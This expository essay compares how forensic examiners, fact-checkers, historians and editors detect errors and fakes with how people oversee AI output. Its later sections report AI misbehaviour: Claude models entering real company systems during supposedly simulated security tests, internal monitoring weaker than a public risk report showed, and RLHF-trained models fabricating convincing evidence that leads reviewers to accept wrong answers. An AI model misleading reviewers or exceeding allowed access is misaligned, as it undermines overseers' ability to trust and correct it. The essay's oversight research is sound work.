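To weigh a match, handwriting examiners need to know how common the shared features are. In *What do the experts know*, Martire, Growns and Navarro (2018) tested this knowledge. A US government project had measured how often American adults used various features, and they obtained the results shortly before their public release. They showed 60 features to 18 court-practising specialists and 77 novices and asked what percentage of American adults wrote that way. A fifth of the features had frequencies near 1%, and the others were near 25%, 50%, 75% and 99%.

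The experts' estimates were wrong by an average of 21 percentage points and the novices' by 26. Answering "50%" every time would have given an average error of about 30, so the experts knew something about how common the features were, but not a great deal. The Psychonomic Society's *Who kidnapped Charles Lindbergh, Jr* reports that about 2% of writers use one of the features, a printed lower-case "z" made with two strokes. An examiner who put the figure at 20% would understate the strength of a match on that feature about tenfold. Mistaking a common feature for a rare one would overstate the match and could help convict an innocent person.

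| Group | Average error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| US experts | 20 |
| Experts from other countries | 22 |
| Novices from other countries | 24 |
| US novices | 28 |

The American novices had presumably seen American handwriting all their lives, yet they did worse than the foreign novices. Exposure alone evidently did not teach them the frequencies. The expert groups were small (eight Americans and ten others), so the gap between them may not mean much.

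These errors do not contradict the low error rates of handwriting examiners in many tests. An examiner can recognise that two samples look alike in an unusual way without being able to quantify how unusual the similarity is. But courts and scientific bodies increasingly want that number, and estimating it seems to be a separate skill, which can probably be taught. *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners* reports that teaching people which features are rare helped even professionals. Martire and colleagues also found that combining several people's estimates with a suitable statistical model reduced the error substantially.

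### Historians and fact-checkers on the web

*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared how websites were judged by ten professional fact-checkers, 25 first-year students at Stanford University, and ten historians with doctorates, who evaluate sources for a living. Participants thought aloud as they worked on live websites, and they could search the internet as they normally would.

In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy has about 64,000 members, and the College is a much smaller group that split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Another task concerned minimumwage.com, which described its parent organisation as a nonprofit that sponsored nonpartisan research. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels was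 behind both the site and its parent organisation. In a third task, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against teacher tenure in California.

| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict on the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Verdict on minimumwage.com, before any hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 40% |
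| Answer on the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable than the College. Five historians gave no clear answer, and 60% of the students preferred the College. Historians often trusted the College's name, logo and scientific layout, and seven of the ten commented on its reference list, which included respectable journals. One historian noted the article's abstract, references and author's medical degree, found nothing wrong with it, and never left the page.

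On average, the fact-checkers left the article after 32 seconds, and the historians who left it at all took 88 seconds. The fact-checkers opened new tabs to see what other sources said about the organisation and only then returned to the article. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. It is an external check, while the historians mostly looked for cues.

Readers who left the page also had to search well. One historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com with a search so loosely worded that the whole first page of results came from the organisation behind it. She gave up and went back to reading the site. The fact-checkers knew how to phrase a search and which outlets were independent, and they read down the list of results before clicking on anything. In the lawsuit task they were the slowest to name the backer, because they took more care over which source to believe.

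One historian spent nearly three minutes of the lawsuit task reading the original court papers, which never mentioned the backer. Going to the primary source is good practice for writing a history of the case but was wrong for this question. Fact-checkers, by contrast, practise on the web every day and can lose their jobs over an error, so they have had the opportunity and the incentive to learn.

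The American College of Pediatricians (2023) objected that the researchers were biased and that their working paper had not been peer reviewed. A version did appear in the journal *Teachers College Record*. The complaint about bias is partly fair for the bullying task, because the researchers decided which verdict on the two organisations was correct. It is much weaker for minimumwage.com, where who ran the site was a matter of fact and the gap was just as wide. The study's small size is a more serious limitation. Two of the ten historians worked much like the fact-checkers, and a few more like them would have changed the averages considerably.

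### Why lies are hard to see

People who judge whether someone is lying face a similar choice between looking for signs in the speaker's demeanour and checking the story. Demeanour is a poor guide. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who assessed strangers' statements on the spot, without special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies, which gives a d′ of only about 0.2.

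Professional experience does not seem to help people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar*, analysed 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. Neither confidence nor experience was significantly related to accuracy. Kahneman and Klein's first condition explains most of this, because behaviour is only weakly related to lying, so experts have little to learn from it.

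Outside the laboratory, people can ask questions, talk to others and wait. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do*, describe a 2002 study in which Park and colleagues asked students how they had discovered a lie. The students had typically found out long afterwards, from another person, physical evidence, a confession or a conflict with something they already knew. The delay also makes the feedback less useful, because someone who learns of a lie weeks later is unlikely to remember the liar's expression well enough to learn from it.

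Sánchez and Masip's own results were less clear-cut. They asked 70 Spanish students how lies can be detected, and then how the students themselves had detected lies. Among the 26 who described one particular lie, only 19% had mentioned outside information when answering the general question, but 73% mentioned it when explaining the real case. In explaining that case, 81% also mentioned the liar's behaviour. Studies of this kind rely on memory and include only lies that people believe they detected, so they cannot measure how often people detect lies. But they suggest that people underrate outside evidence even when they have used it.

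### When fakes are rare

In most experiments on lying, half of the statements are false. Fabrications are usually less common in real material, and people miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. It occurs when people search luggage for weapons and breast scans for tumours.

In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* (2022), Growns, Dunn and colleagues had 116 forensic science students and 108 untrained people judge 100 pairs of fingerprints each. For each pair, participants decided whether both prints came from the same person, then learned whether they were right. Half of the pairs were non-matching for some participants, and only 10% were for the others. The results below treat a non-matching pair as the fake.

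| Share of non-matching pairs | Non-matching pairs caught | Matching pairs wrongly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 55% | 29% |
| 10% | 30% | 13% |

When non-matching pairs were rare, participants wrongly declared 70% of them a match, up from 45%. Their decision threshold shifted, but their ability to tell matches from non-matches hardly changed (these averages give a d′ of about 0.7 in the first row and 0.6 in the second). The trainees were slightly better than the novices at telling them apart, but the effect of rarity was just as large for them. Asking participants to compare the prints region by region did not reduce it.

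The shift is reasonable if all errors are equally harmful. When 10% of pairs do not match, the threshold in the second row classifies about 81% of pairs correctly, while the stricter threshold in the first row classifies only 69% correctly. But some errors are usually more harmful than others. A wrong match can send an innocent person to prison, and checkers looking for fabrications do not want to improve their overall accuracy by catching fewer of them.

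Giving checkers more feedback may not help when nearly every item is genuine, because accurate feedback then mostly teaches them to accept. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports that in *You shall not pass*, an earlier experiment on fake identity cards, feedback worsened the tendency to miss fakes when they are rare.

Weatherford and colleagues then tested people who check identity cards for a living. Participants compared a photograph or video of a face with the photograph on a card, and the card belonged to someone else in 10%, 50% or 90% of cases. Across three online experiments, professionals with at least a year's experience, including bouncers, police officers and border guards, showed much the same pattern as the other participants. The professionals reported their own occupations to a survey company, and the task left out the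 security features that many of them normally check. But the samples were large, with more than 250 professionals in the second experiment and 500 in the third.

Growns and colleagues think practising fingerprint examiners are probably susceptible too, but they did not test any, so the 70% figure should not be applied to examiners. In a test described in the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022*, 226 practising examiners comparing palm prints wrongly declared a match in 0.7% of the relevant comparisons and wrongly ruled one out in 9.5%. Examiners probably see many more matching than non-matching pairs in their work, but they still set a strict threshold for declaring a match. It is unknown whether they would relax it somewhat as non-matches became rarer.

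Warnings and extra time have mostly failed to remove the effect. Short bursts of work in which fakes are common have helped in searches such as baggage screening, but not in detecting fake identity cards. Growns and colleagues suggest that laboratories slip test cases with known answers into examiners' ordinary work. This would make non-matches less rare and let laboratories count misses, which they can never do from casework alone. Another option is to have two people read each case independently, which has reduced misses of rare cancers in breast scans.

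### What examiners should not be told

Outside information helped the fact-checkers and the people who discovered lies, but it can make a forensic examiner's judgments less reliable. In a 2006 experiment by Dror, Charlton and Péron, five experienced fingerprint examiners each received a pair of prints that they had declared a match years earlier. Unaware of this, they were told that the prints came from a case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the Madrid train bombings. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one stood by the original conclusion.

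Five examiners are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers chose a story that nearly gave them the answer. Everyday context, such as a detective's remark that the suspect has confessed, may have a weaker effect. Context can also influence judgments of ambiguous prints more than judgments of clear ones.

A confession may be the best evidence in a case, but it is withheld from the examiner because the court will hear about it separately. If it has also influenced the examiner to find a match, the court will count it twice while believing that it has two independent findings. A fact-checker, by contrast, has to decide whether to trust a source on all the available evidence.

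Some facts about a case are relevant to the examination. A handwriting examiner needs to know that the supposed signer had a broken wrist, but not that the signer's nephew has a criminal record. Some laboratories therefore have a case manager who reads the whole file and passes on only what the examiner needs. The handwriting unit of Victoria Police in Australia adopted such a scheme, which Found and Ganas described in 2013.

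A procedure called *linear sequential unmasking* formally requires examiners to study the disputed item first. They must write down what they see before they look at the known samples, and document any later change to their notes. An examiner who has just seen a suspect's clear print may otherwise start to find its details in a blurred one.

Kukucka notes that second examiners rarely work blind, that is, without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. This weakens the argument that a second check would catch most handwriting errors. In a 2020 field study of bullet and cartridge comparisons, Mattijssen and colleagues found that blind checkers disagreed with the first examiner more often than checkers who knew the first conclusion. This suggests that ordinary checkers partly follow their colleagues, but it does not show who was right, since nobody knew the true answers.

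The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. Experiments show that irrelevant facts can change examiners' conclusions, and examiners cannot be swayed by facts they do not have. There is much less evidence on how many errors the measures prevent in real cases, but they require little beyond the case manager's time and the second examination.

Philologists and peer reviewers would find these methods harder to adopt. A philologist cannot date the language of a gospel fragment without reading what it says about Jesus. A journal can hide authors' names from reviewers, but in the *BMJ* trial with eight planted errors, this did not help reviewers find more of the errors. Editors could instead ask a statistician to check the tables before reading the conclusions, or have two people check the same references separately.

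## Do these skills carry over to checking AI work?

People who check AI output have equivalents of most of the resources that document examiners, historians and editors use. When they check code and calculations, they often have more to work with than a peer reviewer does.

| Expert's resource | Counterpart for AI output | Does an overseer usually have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known samples | Earlier output whose correctness someone has established | Sometimes, but seldom for the same model on the same kind of task |
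| Traces of production | Stock phrases and other habits of style | Yes, but they show only that a machine wrote the text |
| Source dependence | The documents or code that the model drew on | Only if the system links to them |
| Provenance | Logs of prompts, tool calls and results | Developers usually do, while ordinary users may see only part |
| Raw data | Input files, and code that the overseer can rerun | Often for programming and data analysis, seldom for advice |
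| Outside catalogues | Catalogues, official records and independently written tests | Yes for recorded facts, no for new arguments |

Traces of production are the least useful of these resources, because an overseer already knows that a model produced the work. Any reasoning or summary of its actions that the model provides can contain cues, but it cannot serve as an external check because the model wrote it too.

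Known samples help handwriting examiners because a person's handwriting stays fairly stable. A language model has no single style. It can write a contract or a limerick, its manner changes with the prompt, and its developer may replace it within months. Some habits do persist, since Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind nearly all the texts in the test by Desai and colleagues. But knowing whose model wrote a legal memo does not tell a lawyer whether the memo is right. To judge that, the lawyer would need a record of similar memos that someone had checked.

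Such a record matters because a model's errors may not resemble a person's. Experienced reviewers know where their colleagues tend to go wrong, and they treat care in one part of a piece of work as a sign of care in the rest. That inference is risky with a model. In Linardon's test, GPT-4o gave nearly all its invented references a DOI, which a student making up a source would probably leave out. Training a model on reviewers' approval may also favour the errors that reviewers overlook.

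Source dependence is hard to establish for a different reason. Andrew Bernhard could compare the *Gospel of Jesus' Wife* with an online edition because anyone could download it. A model's training text is mostly not public, and a sentence the model writes may not derive from any one passage in that text. If the system searched the web and linked to what it found, the overseer can at least read those pages.

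### Logs and reruns

Logs are the closest counterpart to provenance. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The software that runs it can record every prompt, every tool call (such as a command or search) and every result. If that software writes the log and the model cannot alter it, the log is an external check on the model's account of its own work. When an agent reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, the log should contain a test run.

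Someone still has to look in the right logs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's 2026 search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had entered real companies' computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff noticed these transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

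Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. One person spending a minute on each would need about 4,000 working years. An overseer of AI agents may have far too many records to read, unlike a historian tracing a papyrus, who usually has too few.

An overseer can often get raw data more easily than an editor can. John Carlisle found far more false data once he had the patients' spreadsheets, and someone who asks a model to analyse a spreadsheet already has it. The overseer can also rerun the analysis, whereas no reviewer can rerun a clinical trial. A rerun shows whether the code produces the reported numbers, but the method could still be wrong, since a billing program that omits refunds will omit them on every run.

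### Code that passed its checks

An experiment on people supervising a coding agent included a program with that same fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each work through six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a *silent defect*, an error that the supplied checks did not catch.

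The participants had most of the resources a checker could want. They could reread the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were also warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they failed to fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect than when they did not.

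Few of the failures came from doing nothing. The researchers followed each case through the steps that lead to a repair.

| Step | Cases that reached it, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

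(Participants fixed two more defects without following all these steps.) The largest drop came between the first two steps. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code, without considering what might be wrong with the code. In the billing task, the program had to add up a member's approved charges and subtract refunds. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but would not have exposed the fault, whereas testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, people produced revealing evidence like this but did not see what it meant.

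Programming skill seems to have helped. Participants who rated themselves beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Participants who used AI agents more often did not fix detectably more or fewer defects.

The opposite was true for recognising machine-written prose, where practice with language models helped more than knowledge of the subject. The difference makes sense, because those readers were judging whether a machine wrote the text, while the programmers were looking for false content. An employer hiring someone to supervise a coding agent should therefore probably choose the better programmer over the more frequent user of AI.

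Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. This does not show that more time would have led them to fix more defects, since writing and testing a repair also takes time. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed and only one rated themselves less thorough.

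Halfway through, the participants learned how their first three programs had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. Practice could explain some of the improvement. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognised the defect more often. Their confidence in the tasks with silent defects hardly changed.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly failed task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. In their earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one recalled that finding a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

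The experiment may well understate how often people miss silent defects in ordinary work. A third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third failed visibly, so participants had frequent reminders that the agent made mistakes. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. The silent defects also varied in difficulty: participants fixed 75% in the billing task and 8% in another, so the overall fix rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

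### Judges who know less than the model

Most of the programmers could have written such functions themselves. Scalable oversight is meant for harder cases, where the judge knows less than the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments of this kind. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

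In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. They gave a first answer alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and answered again. They could not consult anything else. Their accuracy rose significantly, from 55% to 71%, but was still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's direct answer every time.

This happened because participants rejected too many good answers. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had already answered wrongly, and 72 of them (37.5%) ended up with the right answer to it. But an overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants failed to settle on the right answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model had been right. Counting the first group as hits and the second as false alarms gives a d′ of about 0.6, so participants had some ability to recognise a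 wrong answer, but not much.

Not all of the 72 successes came from good detection. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its responses, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was wrong but consistent.

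Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were not significantly more accurate than the others overall, but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

In the second experiment, people had more time and access to the web. The participants were 106 freelancers in Britain who had already done a short version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for at least $17.50 a question. They first stated how likely they thought each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up for checking its answer.

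Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, not a significant difference. They had been asked to do about 1,700 hours of research in total, yet on average they did no better than if they had accepted every answer unread. The list may not have helped because many of its suggestions were poor. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

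The participants also grew more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value, but it shifted their confidence in the wrong direction on the questions where they most needed help.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that this was confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Participants may have become surer of the conclusion each time they found support for a claim leading up to it. Such support is easy to find because a long wrong answer can consist mostly of true statements. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 went through the sentence piece by piece, and a participant could have confirmed several pieces that were identical in both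 translations. Only the word for crying differed, and an online dictionary was the obvious place to check it. Finding the silent defects in the programming experiment required the same kind of targeted test.

Another explanation is that some of the questions were misleading. If GPT-4 got a question wrong, the web pages that a layperson finds first may point to the same wrong answer. The results from a small comparison group offer some support for this. The ten people in it did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, and they were also right 73% of the time on average. If the model's answers had been the main cause of the errors, this group should have done better.

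But the ten people's scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the model's answers, and two others got 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers seems to have pulled people towards the model's own score, which would help weaker researchers and hold back stronger ones. Ten people are too few to be sure of this, but a cautious overseer could form a view before reading the model's answer, much as forensic examiners do under linear sequential unmasking.

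The participants in these experiments were not experts in what they judged. A few of the freelancers had worked or studied in law or medicine, and the researchers found no significant benefit from that background. A surgeon would probably have judged the surgical questions better, but scalable oversight has to work when nobody has comparable expertise.

### Why an earlier experiment looked better

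A 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging. People who talked to a language model answered difficult multiple-choice questions more accurately than the model alone or people working without it. The researchers thought that tactics such as cross-examining the model might have helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found little sign that questioning the model helped on the factual questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended with a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended with a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

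That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person has no skill at checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 75% of the questions, whether or not the person knows them. The person answers the first 30% and copies the model on the rest, which gives 30% + 0.75 × 70% = 82.5%. If a better model correctly answers every question the person can, the strategy scores no higher than the model alone.

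The message counts are not strong evidence for this account, because people ask more about harder questions and are more likely to get them wrong. The account also doesn't explain why people with a model beat the model on the other task, reading comprehension, where right and wrong answers took about the same number of messages. But it would explain why the advantage disappeared in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, which used topics that few participants knew anything about. Oversight experiments should therefore measure what judges know beforehand. Otherwise researchers may credit the method with answers that the judges supplied themselves.

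### Whether people learn which systems to trust

Repeated use could in principle teach people how reliable a system is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants answered the questions, discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each, and could then change their answers. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, giving it a record of always being right with some participants and always being wrong with others.

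When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they did not learn to tell the two apart, and followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

The questions were hard enough that people in a preliminary test got only 47% right, so participants had little knowledge to check the chatbot's answers against. The first experiment used psychology undergraduates, and professionals might notice more in their own field. Still, the result fits Kahneman and Klein's view that practice needs good feedback. Jones and colleagues also found that participants tended to rely heavily on the chatbot at first and to trust it less only after evidence of errors. An overseer who never gets such evidence may keep trusting the AI as much as they did at the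 start.

### Teachers and radiologists

Two other studies tested professionals on tasks from their own work. Goulas and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) had more than 1,300 teachers review an unfairly harsh mark. Teachers corrected the mark less when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Unfamiliarity with marking cannot explain this. The result fits automation bias, but some teachers may have thought the mark too harsh and left it because they felt less entitled to overrule a machine.

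In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI system's predictions for some cases and additional patient information for others. The patient information improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not do so consistently. On average, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading of the image, which is the opposite of automation bias.

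The radiologists also tended to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same image and an ambiguous shadow can mislead both. A radiologist who makes this mistake will be too confident when the AI agrees, even while giving it too little weight when it disagrees. Forensic laboratories try to prevent the same double counting by keeping confessions from their examiners.

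The same advice about how much to trust AI would therefore not have suited both groups, since the radiologists trusted it too little and the teachers too much. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why the groups erred in opposite directions. But the radiologists did better with patient information, which suggests that, at least for them, a new source of evidence was more useful than a second opinion on evidence they already had.

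A broader 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

If that pattern holds for newer systems, human approval will increasingly lower average accuracy as models improve. It could still be worthwhile, because stopping one serious error may matter more than introducing many small ones. Researchers should then measure whether overseers catch the serious errors, which average accuracy does not show.

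### Evidence left out of a public report

Outsiders who assess an AI company's safety claims are in much the same position as peer reviewers, since they usually work from a document the company wrote. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. METR reviewed the part about misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers had access to Anthropic's internal version.

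That version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. The examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

The reviewers needed little extra access to change their view of the monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report, which was still Anthropic's own account. The company could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but the published version has no redactions. For METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but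 thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The October review is a single case, and nobody has a verified measure of how good Anthropic's monitoring was. The direction of the change is still informative, because companies choose what to leave out of their public reports. Readers could not have found the missing examples by reading the public version more carefully.

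## When the output is shaped to pass review

Anthropic's staff chose which examples to leave out of the public report, but faults in an AI model's output can also become hard to see without anyone intending it. Developers train language models partly by having people rate outputs, then adjusting the model to produce more of what the raters liked. This training does nothing to discourage faults that the raters overlook, and it encourages any that make an answer more appealing.

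### Forgers who knew the critics' methods

Forgers and critics have shaped each other's work for more than two thousand years. In *Forgers and Critics* (1990), Anthony Grafton argues that scholars developed much of their skill at judging texts by exposing forgeries, and that forgers learned what scholars looked for. *Forgery in the ancient world* (Godfrey, 2009), a blogger's notes on the book, gives an early case. The Greek historian Theopompus doubted an inscribed peace treaty because it used an alphabet that Athens had not yet adopted at the treaty's supposed date. A forger who had heard this argument would know to use the older letters.

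The *Letter of Aristeas*, probably from the second century BCE, imitates the critics more closely. It tells how scholars translated the Jewish law into Greek for the library of Alexandria. Alexandrian critics corrected texts by comparing manuscripts, and the forger describes the translators doing the same. He also quotes a memorandum from the librarian, Demetrius, word for word. But the king in the story disliked Demetrius, who never ran the library under him.

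Annius of Viterbo published a collection of forged ancient histories in 1498 and also gave his readers rules for judging sources. According to Karwansaray Publishers' *Heroes 6*, he ranked direct records of events above histories based on older accounts. He attributed one of his forgeries to Manetho, an Egyptian priest with access to the ancient archives, so it ranked high under this rule. The rule is sensible, and historians still use a version of it.

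The blog post *a critical perspective* quotes Grafton comparing a forgery to a flight simulator, which shows the pilot a detailed picture straight ahead and a crude one at the edges. The illusion works until the reader looks away from the centre. In Grafton's history, each exposed forgery teaches later critics as well as later forgers. Training a language model is more one-sided, because thousands of ratings adjust the model while the raters seldom find out which faults they missed.

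### A writer who supplied his own evidence

The journalist Stephen Glass knew firsthand how his magazine checked its articles. He joined *The New Republic*, a political magazine in Washington, as an intern in 1995. Robertson (1998), in *Shattered Glass at The New Republic*, reports that he soon became an assistant editor, in effect a fact-checker, and then an associate editor. *Commonweal* magazine mentions a report that he had helped establish the checking procedures. Between June 1996 and May 1998, he put invented material into more than 40 articles for *The New Republic* and other publications.

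The fact-checkers relied on a writer's notes and supporting material, so Glass invented those too. According to *In re Glass* (2014), the Supreme Court of California decision that refused him admission as a lawyer, one former checker testified that Glass had a superior reputation for accuracy because his notes were so thorough. When Glass could not support a fact, he would promise to phone the source and soon return with confirmation, which made the checker more confident that the process was working. Glass also tended to leave the checking until the last minute, when everyone had to rush.

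Adam Penenberg, a reporter for a *Forbes* website, exposed Glass while trying to follow up an article about a teenage hacker and a software company called Jukt Micronics. Penenberg asked California's tax board and secretary of state about the company, searched for its telephone number under all 15 of the state's area codes, and found nothing. Glass responded with a website, a voicemail box and business cards, and got his brother to pose as a source. These might have satisfied a checker who only called the number Glass supplied, but Glass could not add a company to California's tax records.

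Charles Lane, the editor, then spent three or four weeks reviewing all 42 articles Glass had written for the magazine and concluded that 27 contained fabrications. Years later, Lane learned from Glass's application to the California bar that four others were also partly invented. He had not suspected those four, although he already knew when he reviewed them that Glass was a fabricator.

### Why rising approval can mislead

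Glass set out to deceive his checkers, but training on approval can produce the same kind of error without intent. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 10% of the drafts a reviewer receives are flawed, and that the reviewer passes 95% of the sound drafts and 30% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the reviewer accepts 855 sound ones and 30 flawed ones, so 3.4% of the accepted work is flawed. In general,

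flawed share of accepted work = fm / (fm + (1 − f)s),

where f is the share of drafts that are flawed, m the share of flawed drafts that pass, and s the share of sound drafts that pass.

Now suppose training raises the pass rate of flawed drafts to 70% without making them less common. The flawed share of accepted work rises to 7.6%. The reviewer's overall approval rate also rises, from 88.5% to 92.5%, which looks like progress. Real progress could produce the same approval rate, as the last row of the table shows.

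| Situation | Flawed drafts | Flawed drafts passed | Approval rate | Flawed share of accepted work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 30% | 88.5% | 3.4% |
| Flaws equally common but harder to see | 10% | 70% | 92.5% | 7.6% |
| Flaws rarer but equally easy to see | 3.8% | 30% | 92.5% | 1.2% |

A developer who looks only at approval cannot tell the last two situations apart, although accepted work is six times as likely to be flawed in one as in the other. To distinguish them, someone has to check a sample of the accepted drafts by a better method. In a sample of 200, a thorough check should find about 15 flawed drafts in the bad case and two or three in the good one.

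Selection by an imperfect reviewer can improve the work while making the remaining faults harder for that reviewer to find. Suppose half of the original flawed drafts have an obvious fault, which the reviewer passes 10% of the time, and half have a subtle one, which the reviewer passes 50% of the time. If a developer trains a new model that exactly imitates the accepted drafts, only 3.4% of its drafts will be flawed. But five in six of those flawed drafts will have a subtle fault, so the reviewer will pass 43% of the flawed drafts instead of 30%.

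The accepted work gets worse only if the model finds ways to win approval other than being right. This is most likely when a convincing answer is much easier to produce than a correct one.

### An experiment with human reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided the first direct evidence that training can make a model's errors harder for people to catch. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually collect people's ratings, train a *reward model* to predict them, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

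In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 participants were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, who had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Participants did not know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

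For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

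| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Change in overall approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Participants therefore accepted wrong outputs about 24 percentage points more often in reading and 18 points more often in programming, while the models' accuracy barely changed. Those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so reduced effort does not explain the increase.

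Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, sometimes starting with one choice and ending with the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. One participant accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up.
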